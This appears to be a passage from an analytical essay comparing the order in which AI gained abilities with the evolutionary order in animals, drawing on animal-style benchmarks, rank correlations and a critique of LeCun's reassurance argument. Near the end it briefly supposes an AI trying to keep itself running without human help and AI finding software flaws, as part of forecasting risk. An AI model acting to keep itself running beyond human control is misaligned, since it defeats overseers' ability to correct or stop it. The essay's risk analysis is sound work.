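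Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. The written results partly support this conclusion, because a model that reasoned only from the comparisons would do equally well whether the comparisons ranked elephants above mice or mice above elephants. The result for the animal procedure is harder to interpret. If the first word beats the second and the second beats the third, the first doesn't necessarily beat the third, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a subject that guesses on a new pair has not made a logical error.

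Animals that pass may not be reasoning either. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute between researchers who take such results as direct evidence of reasoning and others who explain them by conditioned association, in which an animal prefers items it connects more strongly with reward. Both groups may be right about some animals. Drake University's *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus harms performance only in pigeons that don't rely on this kind of association.

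Transitive inference is hard to place in any evolutionary order. Wasps pass the test, which could mean that the ability is older than the vertebrates or that association is enough to pass it. The ability is also hard to date in AI, because GPT-4o had it in 2024 according to the written test but not according to the animal test.

### Ten levels of the Animal-AI Testbed

In 2019 Animal-AI's developers launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with over 60 entrants, who submitted programs without knowing which tasks would decide the result. Those tasks became the Animal-AI Testbed, a test battery (a fixed set of tasks, each aimed at a different ability). It has 300 tests in three variants each, or 900 in all.

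In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave 40 of the tasks to three leading models of the time: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used four tasks from each of the ten levels, and each model tried every task three times. In an earlier study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 had played the same 40 tasks.

| Level | What the player has to do | Results for the three models |
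|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach a reward in a large arena | Some success |
| 2. Preferences | Choose between rewards of different value | Some success |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round or over walls and ramps | Low |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach a reward without touching anything harmful | Very low |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where a reward must be, or knock it off a ledge | Occasional success |
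| 6. Generalisation | Do similar tasks in surroundings of a different colour | Occasional success |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going while the lights are out | Close to zero |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find a reward behind an obstacle | Occasional success |
| 9. Numerosity | Tell larger numbers of rewards from smaller ones | Very low |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use a tool to get a reward | Very low |

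The children did better overall at every level. But at levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, at least one model did at least as well as about a quarter of the children. The models never beat the ten best competition programs, which had trained in the arena, although they came close at some levels where both did badly.

The designers arranged the levels roughly by difficulty, and most of the later tasks require the skills from the earlier ones. A model that can't steer towards a ball, for example, will fail the tool test even if it understands the tool. This could explain why the results appear to follow the evolutionary order, with some success at finding food and almost none at using tools.

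The models were also at a serious disadvantage. They wrote short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees, and saw one still image after each script finished. A model that turned right round in one script could therefore miss a ball at its side. The models could send at most 30 scripts per task, while the children and the competition programs could adjust their movements continuously until time ran out. The children could also improve over the 40 tasks, but the models started each one afresh.

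The instructions told the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. If a ball is 15 units away and 12 degrees off centre, a player that goes straight ahead will pass about three units to one side of it. Mecattaf and colleagues report that the models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and just missed it, which this instruction may help explain.

The researchers repeated the three easiest levels with a worked example added to the instructions, because the children had watched a two-minute introductory video. The example made little difference overall, though GPT-4o improved enough at level 3 to reach the lower end of the children's range. Nobody seems to have published Testbed results for models from 2025 or 2026, so the Testbed provides little evidence about what current AI can do.

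### Rodent tests in text

Newer models have taken a different set of tests. Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, turned nine standard rodent experiments into grids of text characters, and estimated from published studies how often trained rodents would succeed:

| Test | What the animal has to do | Estimated rodent success |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a platform hidden under the water | 85% |
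| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach a goal through radiating corridors | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from several arms without going back | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | See an item, wait, then choose a different one | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever for a reward | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other side before a shock | 70% |
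| Place preference | Spend time where rewards appeared earlier | 75% |

A model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is. In every test, it gets the same instruction to maximise its reward and the same general advice, such as repeating whatever works, but it isn't told the goal. It chooses up to eight actions at a time, sees a record of its last five exchanges with the simulation, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

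Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7%, the highest of the 13 models, while the rodents averaged 78.9%. Three other frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) also beat the rodent average. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored 68.0%, and an agent that moved at random scored 38.0%.

Opus 4.7's lead over rodents is small and uncertain. Each frontier model except GPT-4.1, which had fewer trials, took each test ten times in each of three views: a map from above, a close-up centred on the player and a crude first-person view. Bugaud counted only the best view for each test. The averages therefore amount to 78 successes in 90 trials for Opus 4.7 and 71 for the rodents.

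Counting only the best view also inflates the scores. A model with a true success rate of 70% in every view would average about 82% under this rule. Using the map view alone lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, which might be slightly better or slightly worse than the rodents.

No rodent took these nine tests in the same form as the models, so Bugaud converted measurements such as the length of a swim into passes and failures. He describes the resulting rodent figures as order-of-magnitude reference points. They are estimates for animals after several training sessions, whereas the models had no practice.

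Some tests also stopped measuring the intended ability when they were converted to text. In a real water maze, the animal can't see the platform and has to remember where it is in relation to landmarks around the pool. The text version marks the platform with a visible symbol, and a simple program that searches the grid for goal symbols finds it every time. A language model could do the same without any memory for places.

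Small changes in the set-up also changed the scores a lot. One open-weight model scored from 20% to 57%, depending on details such as how much of its history it saw and how many actions it chose at once. It did better when it saw less history. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as describing a model together with its interface, which is a sensible way to read animal tests too.

### The radial arm maze and the shuttle box

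The overall average doesn't show the two results most relevant to evolutionary order. In the radial arm maze, eight corridors lead out from a centre, and four contain food. The animal has to collect all the food without revisiting a corridor, so it must remember where it has been. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time. No open-weight model did better than 10%, but Opus 4.7 succeeded in all ten trials in its best view and Opus 4.6 in nine.

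With so few trials, luck could have affected the results. A model only as good as a rodent would score ten out of ten in at least one of the three views about one time in twelve. Opus 4.6's strong result makes luck a less likely explanation, and the gap between these models and the open-weight ones is very large.

Earlier language models were very bad at this kind of memory. In *MazeEval* (2025), they had to navigate mazes using the distances to the walls. They rarely hit a wall, but every failure came from entering the same cell ten or more times, even though the models had a complete record of their route. If Bugaud's results hold up, later models with the same kind of design have largely overcome this weakness, so the basic design of language models did not cause it.

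In the shuttle box test, a shock follows a signal unless the animal crosses to the other compartment in time. The rodent figure is again 70%. Most frontier models scored 10% to 40%, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 60%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model, scored 95%. A much simpler program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation scored 100%, although it never solved the spatial mazes.

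Several of the best language models fail at a kind of learning that even fish can manage, but do well on a memory test that rodents find difficult. This looks like a reversal of the evolutionary order.

Bugaud suggests that the frontier models fail because they are cautious. They may avoid moving until they have worked out what the reward depends on. This delay matters little in the radial arm maze, where a trial can last 400 steps. A shuttle-box trial lasts only 50 steps, and a model that chooses eight actions at a time uses them up in seven turns. Hesitation is also unusually harmful in the shuttle box because staying put is the wrong response.

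The comparison with rats is unfair in other ways too. The rat figure comes from the fifth session of 30 trials, by which time the rats had had at least 120 chances to learn what the signal meant, while most frontier models had ten in each view. The rats had also exercised on a treadmill for a long period, which improves this kind of learning. Rats that had not exercised reached about 53%, less than Haiku 4.5.

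Caution is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could do so by giving the models 150 trials and seeing whether they catch up with the rats. The high scores also need checking, because a model that kept moving from side to side might avoid many shocks without learning anything about the signal. Researchers could detect this by leaving the signal out and counting how often the model still crossed.

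The simple table-based program can learn to avoid a shock, and its method is decades older than today's language models. So even if the frontier models really can't learn this, it wouldn't mean that AI gained the ability late. A programmer could also have solved the radial arm maze long ago with a program that listed the corridors it had visited. The order in which language models pass these two tests therefore doesn't establish the order in which AI as a whole gained the abilities.

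The weaker models fit the evolutionary order better than the frontier models did. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 98% at pressing a lever for a reward, 70% in the shuttle box and about 57% across three tests of spatial learning. Learning from reward is the oldest of these abilities, and the other two probably date from early vertebrates. But rodents also do best at pressing the lever, so it may just be the easiest test. The frontier models departed from this order because they did worse than the weaker models in the shuttle box.

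### Finding the way

Spatial ability is a better test of the evolutionary argument than avoiding shocks, because it evolved very early and language models have done poorly at it in many different experiments. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) presents 15 tests built from research on animals and people. In five of them, the model watches a video of a walk through an unfamiliar environment, then has to point towards landmarks, judge distances, choose the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The shortcut test, a standard check for a mental map, goes back to work that the psychologist Edward Tolman published in 1948.

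| Test | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to landmarks | 82.8 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 25 |
| Judging distances | 83.2 | 36.5 | 34.4 | 25 |
| Choosing the map | 96.6 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 25 |
| Retracing the route | Not measured | 6.6 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Finding a shortcut | Not measured | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0 |

The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers. The scores for the two route tests also depend on how direct the model's path was. The models did better on those two tests when they saw a map from above instead of a first-person view, but they still scored below 30. On a different kind of spatial test, picking out target characters in a grid of text, GPT-4o scored 98.8% and people scored 96%.

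Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fell short of animals' spatial intelligence. But most of the evidence is about people, because no animal took these tests and some, such as choosing between four maps, would hardly be possible for a rat. The shortcut test supports the conclusion best because it is close to what animals do.

They also point out that no known animal combines such advanced skills with such poor spatial ability, and that spatial cognition is thought to be a prerequisite for higher cognition in animals. If it is, that prerequisite doesn't apply to language models.

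All those scores are from 2024. Newer models still score well below people, but they have taken different tests, so their scores don't measure progress directly. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 on a broad set of spatial tasks and people scored 87.8. The gap was widest on tasks testing understanding of spatial relations, where GPT-5.4 scored 44.3 and people scored 85.7. The researchers think the main difficulty is keeping track of how things are arranged when the viewpoint changes, more than multi-step reasoning.

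Animals usually have to decide where to look, while most tests of AI supply all the information. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models explore simulated rooms and then answer questions about the layout. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 when it was given a record of someone else's exploration and 46.0 when it had to explore. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 60.5 to 57.3. Simple programs with fixed rules covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models took at least 14 and learned no more.

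After the models had explored the rooms, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned some of the objects. The models often kept reporting the old positions even after they had seen the new ones. Many animals make a similar mistake in the A-not-B task, where they keep searching the old hiding place. The models made the error more often with images than with written descriptions of the rooms, so poor vision is probably part of the cause.

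*World2Mind* (2026) reduced some of these problems by giving models software that supplies a map-like description of a scene, independent of the viewer's position. On a test based on videos of real places, this improved Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17.7% and GPT-5.2's by 7.3%. Claude's largest gain was 30.6%, in route planning. Models therefore seem to have more difficulty turning images into a map than using the map.

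Training can also produce a map without any added tool. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small GPT-2-type language models on movements around simple grids. One model learned from random walks, similar to an animal's foraging, and developed an internal representation that worked like a map. Another learned only from the shortest routes to a goal and continued to rely on explicit directions. The models shared a design, so the difference came from their training data. The grids were far simpler than a real environment, but if the same is true of larger models, they may navigate poorly because their training data contains so little wandering.

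## The order in which AI gained its abilities

Dating the arrival of AI's abilities takes a criterion for each one, and any machine that meets it has to count, however simple. The criteria below require a machine to do about as well as a capable person. Counting the first crude demonstration would be too lenient, because researchers had shown some version of nearly every ability by the mid-1970s.

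### Six abilities and their dates

| Ability | Criterion | First met |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward | Learns a difficult game from wins and losses, to near the level of the best players | 1992 |
| Object recognition | Matches people at picking out everyday objects in photographs | 2010s |
| Language | Converses fluently with the general public on almost any subject | 2022 |
| Formal mathematics | Proves results that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove | 2025–26 |
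| Navigation | Finds its way around unfamiliar places of every kind as well as a person | Not yet |
| Dexterous handling | Handles unfamiliar everyday objects as quickly and reliably as a person | Not yet |

The first date is for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM. It played against itself, received a reward only for winning, and came close to the level of the best human players. Cruder reward learning is much older. In 1951, Marvin Minsky built a machine that learned to get through a simulated maze.

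Erdil's example of object recognition is drawing a box around every cat in a photograph. He says computers matched people at such tasks only in the 2010s, although they could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s. Narayanan similarly dates the breakthrough in object recognition to 2012 or 2013. A stricter criterion, such as reliably counting objects that partly hide one another, would give a date at least ten years later.

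We date language in AI to the release of ChatGPT because earlier programs could keep up a conversation only on a narrow subject or by turning the user's words back into questions.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the criterion for mathematics. Kelly and colleagues describe it as a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement about a whole family of functions. They also mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. The exact month of the proof doesn't affect the order, because any date in 2025 or 2026 puts research mathematics after conversation and before the two physical skills.

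Navigation is the hardest ability to assign a date to. Robots have been mapping buildings and planning routes through them since the 2000s, and driverless cars carry passengers. But no single machine can navigate as wide a range of places as a person can, and language models still do badly on tests of maps and routes. Handling objects is further off. Neither ability has arrived by these criteria, so placing navigation before handling is a forecast, though a fairly safe one because robots are much better at getting around than at using their hands.

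### Comparing the two orders

In the evolutionary order, learning from reward comes first, followed by recognising objects by sight, navigating with a map, dexterous handling, language and mathematics. Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair, and six abilities make 15 pairs. On the dates in the table, four pairs disagree, because language and mathematics each arrived before navigation and before handling. The other 11 agree, so

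tau = (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47

By this count, AI has followed the evolutionary order more often than it has reversed it. Moravec's paradox accounts for the four pairs that disagree. People seldom mention the pairs that agree, such as reward learning before language and language before research mathematics. About one random order in seven would match the evolutionary order at least as well, so the agreement isn't strong evidence of a link.

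The result also depends heavily on the criteria. If formal reasoning counts as beginning with the theorem prover of 1956 and the chess programs that followed it, mathematics moves from fourth place to first, ahead of all five abilities that evolved before it. Language still comes before navigation and handling, so seven pairs are out of evolutionary order and tau falls to 0.07.

The correlation is negative for a list closer to Moravec's own examples: seeing, walking and playing checkers, which evolved in that order. In AI, checkers programs came first, then machines that could see, then robots that could walk well. Only one of the three pairs, seeing and walking, is in the same order in both.

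| Items and criteria | Order in AI | Pairs that agree | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six abilities, as dated above | Reward, recognition, language, mathematics, navigation, handling | 11 of 15 | 0.47 |
| The same six, with mathematics from 1956 | Mathematics, reward, recognition, language, navigation, handling | 8 of 15 | 0.07 |
| The same six as in the first row, with navigation from the 2000s | Reward, navigation, recognition, language, mathematics, handling | 12 of 15 | 0.60 |
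| Seeing, walking and checkers | Checkers, seeing, walking | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

These codings are illustrations, and the sign of tau depends on which abilities are included. Adding arithmetic to the second row as a seventh ability, dated to the 1940s, would lower tau to −0.14. Adding algebra, chess and bookkeeping could strengthen the reversal further, because all three are recent human inventions that computers could handle early.

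The evolutionary dates are also uncertain. Nobody knows whether our ancestors could recognise objects by sight before they had mental maps of their surroundings, and both abilities may go back to the early vertebrates. Swapping the order of these two abilities changes the 0.07 in the second row to −0.07. Forecasters should check which abilities were included before accepting a claim that AI is following evolution or reversing it.

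### The uneven profile of late 2026

A list of dates also doesn't show how far apart the abilities are now. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so they usually succeed even at vision. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model, from a different company, attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%).

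Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so many errors would involve pictures even if the models saw and reasoned equally well. But the figures work out at an error rate of at least 12% on questions with pictures and at most 6% on those without. Extra reasoning doesn't help much with the visual ones. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On vision it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. (A model counts as reliable on a question if it gets four versions of it right, four times each.)

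People working without calculators or other tools did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions, at 76% and 77%, and best on visual ones, at 84%. The models did best on mathematics, at 98%, and worst on vision, at 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

This is the clearest reversal in any of the 2026 studies, but the way the researchers selected questions made a reversal more likely. They kept a question only if it looked easy for people, at least one model got it wrong, and the failure would seem absurd in such a capable system. That leaves out most tasks that are easy for both people and models, or hard for both. Narayanan makes the same objection to the paradox in general. The selection doesn't obviously explain why the models did worse on vision than on mathematics, since the researchers looked for failures in both.

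Other vision tests gave similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something that the picture implied but didn't show. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 62% of the counting questions, compared with 16% of the questions overall. Failures shared by every model are less likely to come from a quirk in one company's training.

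But models sometimes score higher than people on visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about positions and distances in real scenes after something has moved. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of the questions about relative position correctly, and people answered 87.2%. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects were near another, the scores were 85.6% and 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People erred mainly because they failed to update their picture of the scene. On questions about which object was closer, every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement. Zhang and colleagues saw models make much the same error in simulated rooms.

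The visual weakness is also shrinking quickly in some models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was reliable on 30.5% of the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 62.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%, not far below its 98.3% on mathematics.

### Common sense and shared dimensions

Two studies looked at a broader range of abilities. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 experiments on human common sense into a form that both people and models could complete, then tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments included guessing what someone believes, deciding who is to blame for an accident and predicting how objects will move.

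Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on how much of the variation in people's average answers its own answers accounted for. The best models reached 0.59 on written experiments, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. Answers from one half of the human participants predicted those of the other half with a score of at least 0.92. The models had improved over the two years, but much more slowly than on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where they came close to full marks.

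The comparison of speeds is loose because the two scales differ. A fit of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of the answers were right, and many of the questions, such as those about blame, have no right answer. A model could also fit badly because it reasons better than people do, but Wu and colleagues found little sign of that. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's fit was also better in the experiments where it did well compared with people.

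Gemini's worst subject was physical reasoning, with an average fit of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. That matches Moravec's expectation that abilities that evolved early will lag in AI. But within a single subject, Gemini fitted some experiments almost perfectly and others hardly at all, so the subject is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI abilities fall into the groups that psychologists use for human abilities. They gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. The scores varied along two shared dimensions. The first accounted for 39% of the variation and was closely related to model size, so larger models tended to do better across the tasks. The second was weak and changed when the researchers left out some families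 of models.

Grouping tasks by psychological ability did little to help predict the models' scores. If the tasks in a group drew on one underlying ability, a model's scores on all but one of them should help predict its score on the remaining one. They improved the prediction by only 3%, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. In these models, a word such as "memory" may not refer to a single ability, although a list like the six abilities above assumes that it does. For example, with the digits still in view, the models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people working from memory. But when repeating three-digit lists backwards, the models got 61% right and people got 96%.

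Hou and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 141 billion parameters, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might give different results. Among the models they tested, a single scale explains some of the variation, as Bostrom's ladder would suggest. But it leaves most of it unexplained, and it doesn't predict the order in which abilities will arrive.

### Four explanations of the order

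When AI gained each ability may depend on how long ago the ability evolved, how much training data was available, whether a computer can check the answers automatically, and how much effort researchers put in. Robot hands are a poor way to choose between these explanations. Fine control of the hands is old, recordings of it are scarce, and attempts are slow to check, and each of these would make it arrive late. Abilities for which the explanations predict different timing provide better evidence.

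| Case | Evolutionary age | Training data | Checkable answers | Research effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Late | Early | Early | Early | 2010s, before fluent conversation |
| Smell | Late | Late | Late | Late | Narrow uses only |
| Open-ended research judgment | Early | Unclear | Late | Early | Still behind experts |

Object recognition evolved very early, which suggests that AI should have gained it late. AI did gain it long after arithmetic and chess, but about a decade before fluent conversation, which evolved much more recently. The available data explains this order better than evolutionary age does. In 2012 researchers could train a network on more than a million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and the labels let them check every answer automatically. Effort mattered less, because researchers had worked on vision since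 the 1960s with little success until they had both the photographs and faster chips.

The computers of the 1950s multiplied numbers and proved theorems by following rules that programmers had written down. Their abilities depended on whether anyone could state how to do a task, and because they learned nothing, neither data nor feedback explains them. Vision was out of reach because, as Minsky observed, we are least aware of what our minds do best. The cause of the order may therefore have changed once machines began to learn from examples. If so, chess and checkers belong to one sequence and language to another, and a single tau calculated across both would mix them.

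Erdil can account for object recognition because he considers training data as well as evolutionary age, and a million labelled photographs can make up for a less efficient way of learning. But his combined explanation is harder to test than either one alone, because whenever an evolutionarily old ability arrives early in AI, he can attribute that to the training data.

Machine smell is poor, but this doesn't help to test evolutionary age, because all four explanations predict that smell would come late. Few people have recorded smells in a form that a machine can use, few researchers work on the problem, and people often disagree about what they are smelling. A better test is to add data and see whether machine smell improves. In 2023 Brian Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules and people's descriptions of their smells. For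 new molecules, the network's descriptions were closer to a trained panel's average than the typical panel member's were.

That result suggests that the order depends more on data than on evolutionary age, because only the supply of examples had changed. The success was narrow, though, since the network worked from the chemical structure of single molecules, while a dog follows one scent through a mixture of hundreds. Erdil could also reply that smell is a weak test of his view, because selection on it seems to have weakened in apes.

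Wu and colleagues suggest that checkable answers help to explain the fast progress in mathematics and coding. Physical reasoning is a problem for this explanation, because Gemini matched people least closely there even though a computer can easily check a prediction about where a ball will land. Wu and colleagues add that in physical tasks a model first has to work out from images or video what is moving and how, whereas a mathematical problem is already written in symbols. A checkable answer is of limited use to a model that gets this first step wrong.

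### Research with and without a score

Judging which research to do is a recent ability, and few people are good at it. If recent abilities come easily to machines, AI should have this one early. AI companies also have strong reasons to want it, because it would speed up their own work. But nobody can check such a judgment quickly, since it may take years to find out whether a research idea was good. Research papers provide plenty of training data, but they mostly leave out the failed experiments and abandoned ideas that researchers learn from.

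Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks, though they expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which researchers with two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions and AI agents tried to answer them. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1. They complained of poorly motivated experiments, unreadable prose and no new contribution.

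Two papers are a small sample, but a larger test had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists proposed follow-up studies to their own papers and set the standard for a good one. Nine frontier agents produced 135 submissions, none of which met all three of the test's conditions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgment separately from the rest of research work. A model read two proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models at general agent tasks, did little better than guessing.

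With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, and a model might sometimes have been right to disagree with the researchers. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. Even so, the models did far worse here than one would expect from their mathematical ability. Evolutionary age can't explain the difference, because both abilities are among the most recent human abilities.

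The strongest counterevidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments once someone has set the problem. In eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the model decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

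Their main measure was the computing time needed to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the recent gain is mainly in speed.

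The models weren't better than the experts at everything. The strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 model submissions for novelty and found no component that was new to the field. None of the human submissions contained one either, so the test shows only that forty hours on one chip was enough to beat experts without inventing anything.

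TasteVal fits the explanation based on checkable answers fairly well, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a computer could score within minutes. When they hid the score from the models on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so comparing them with the models under this condition is unfair to the models.

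If the drops are real, they support Kapoor and colleagues' point that models do worse without a score, but not that the gap is growing. In these tasks, the newer model lost about half its multiplier and the older one slightly more than half. When ability doubles every three months, losing half of it amounts to a delay of about three months. That is much less than a chasm, although these tasks, unlike the ones the human reviewers rejected, had a clear problem and a hidden right answer.

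Whether a task is checkable can also change. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checking program would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked impossible to verify. But progress had been steady throughout when measured in small steps. Some kinds of research judgment that nobody can score in 2026 may also become checkable as attempts improve. Others, such as deciding which problem is worth ten years of work, will probably stay slow to check however good the attempts become.

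## What animal comparisons can and cannot warn of

If AI gained abilities in the order animals evolved them, its failure to match a rat or a cat would be a good reason to think that dangerous AI is far away. Yann LeCun often makes this comparison. He told a summit that trying to reproduce human intelligence is premature because "we can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence," according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. He still held this view in 2026, when Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* reported him as saying that language models fool us into thinking they are smart because they can manipulate language.

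It takes four steps to get from the comparison to reassurance about danger:

1. An AI would need human-like intelligence to do severe harm.
2. AI has to match a rat, and then a cat, before it can match a human.
3. AI has not matched a rat or a cat.
4. Therefore severe harm from AI is a long way off.

LeCun mostly argues about when human-level AI will arrive and whether language models can lead to it, so he does not have to accept the first step, but his audience can easily add it themselves.

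### Where the reassuring argument fails

The third step is roughly right. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as rodents in text versions of nine laboratory tests, but no machine can do everything a rat does, which includes finding food in an unfamiliar building and escaping from a cat.

The problem with the first two steps is that "human-like intelligence" can mean two things. It may mean everything an ordinary person can do, including crossing a cluttered room and picking up a cup. A machine that could do all that would have matched a cat in most respects, so the second step is close to true by definition. But the first step is then implausible, because a thief can break into a bank's computers without crossing a room. The term may instead mean only the abilities that a particular kind of harm requires. The first step is then true by definition, but the second is true only if those abilities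 can't arrive before a cat's.

If AI capabilities don't arrive in evolutionary order, AI could become good at finding flaws in software before it matches animals at physical tasks. AI was proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove while robots still couldn't reliably tidy an unfamiliar living room. Finding software flaws is more like proving theorems, because the material is text, a computer can check whether an attack works, and the task doesn't involve handling objects.

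Even for harms that need the full range of human abilities, AI's failure to match a cat doesn't show that the harm is far off. It shows that some abilities are missing, but not how long they will take to develop. If a cat's abilities happen to be the last to arrive, AI might fall short of a cat until shortly before it matches a person.

The argument is partly right, because some dangers do depend on abilities that evolved early. A robot soldier has to find its way through buildings it has never seen. An AI that tried to keep itself running without human help would need machines that could repair power lines and replace broken computers. As long as robots can't do these things, those dangers are further off. But a forecaster learns this by listing what each danger requires and checking whether AI can do it. Comparing AI with a cat is a poor substitute for that check, because cats also lack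 some of the required abilities, such as repairing power lines.

People can also supply an ability that an AI lacks. An AI without hands can't mix chemicals, but it could instruct a person who doesn't know the chemistry. An AI's lack of an evolutionarily old ability is therefore most reassuring about harms it would have to cause alone.

LeCun could defend a version of the second step that doesn't mention animals. TechSpot reports his view that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. If a dangerous plan needs all of these, language models can't carry it out until they have them. The recent proofs make it hard to believe that models lack reasoning, but the argument is more plausible for plans that involve weeks of activity in the physical world.

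### How much comfort to take from the ladder

A forecaster who isn't sure whether the ladder is right can still work out how much comfort to take from it. Suppose AI hasn't reached some animal-level milestone, a marker such as "AI as capable as a mouse". Suppose also that the chance of AI gaining a certain dangerous ability soon is 2% if the ladder holds, because AI would have to pass the mouse first, and 40% if there is no ladder. If the forecaster's degree of belief in the ladder is p, the overall chance is

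0.02 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p)

| Belief in the ladder | Contribution if the ladder holds | Contribution if there is no ladder | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 36.0% | 36.2% |

The 2% and 40% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Even if a forecaster is 80% sure of the ladder, five-sixths of the risk she estimates comes from the possibility that it is wrong. She would have to be more than 92% sure of the ladder to bring the overall chance below 5%.

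She should also lower p when AI gains abilities out of sequence. Say she starts at 0.8 and then learns that AI has proved a famous conjecture before any robot could match a mouse. If she thought this had a 10% chance of happening with a ladder that allows some exceptions, and a 50% chance without one, Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

and the chance of the dangerous ability arriving soon rises from 9.6% to about 23%.

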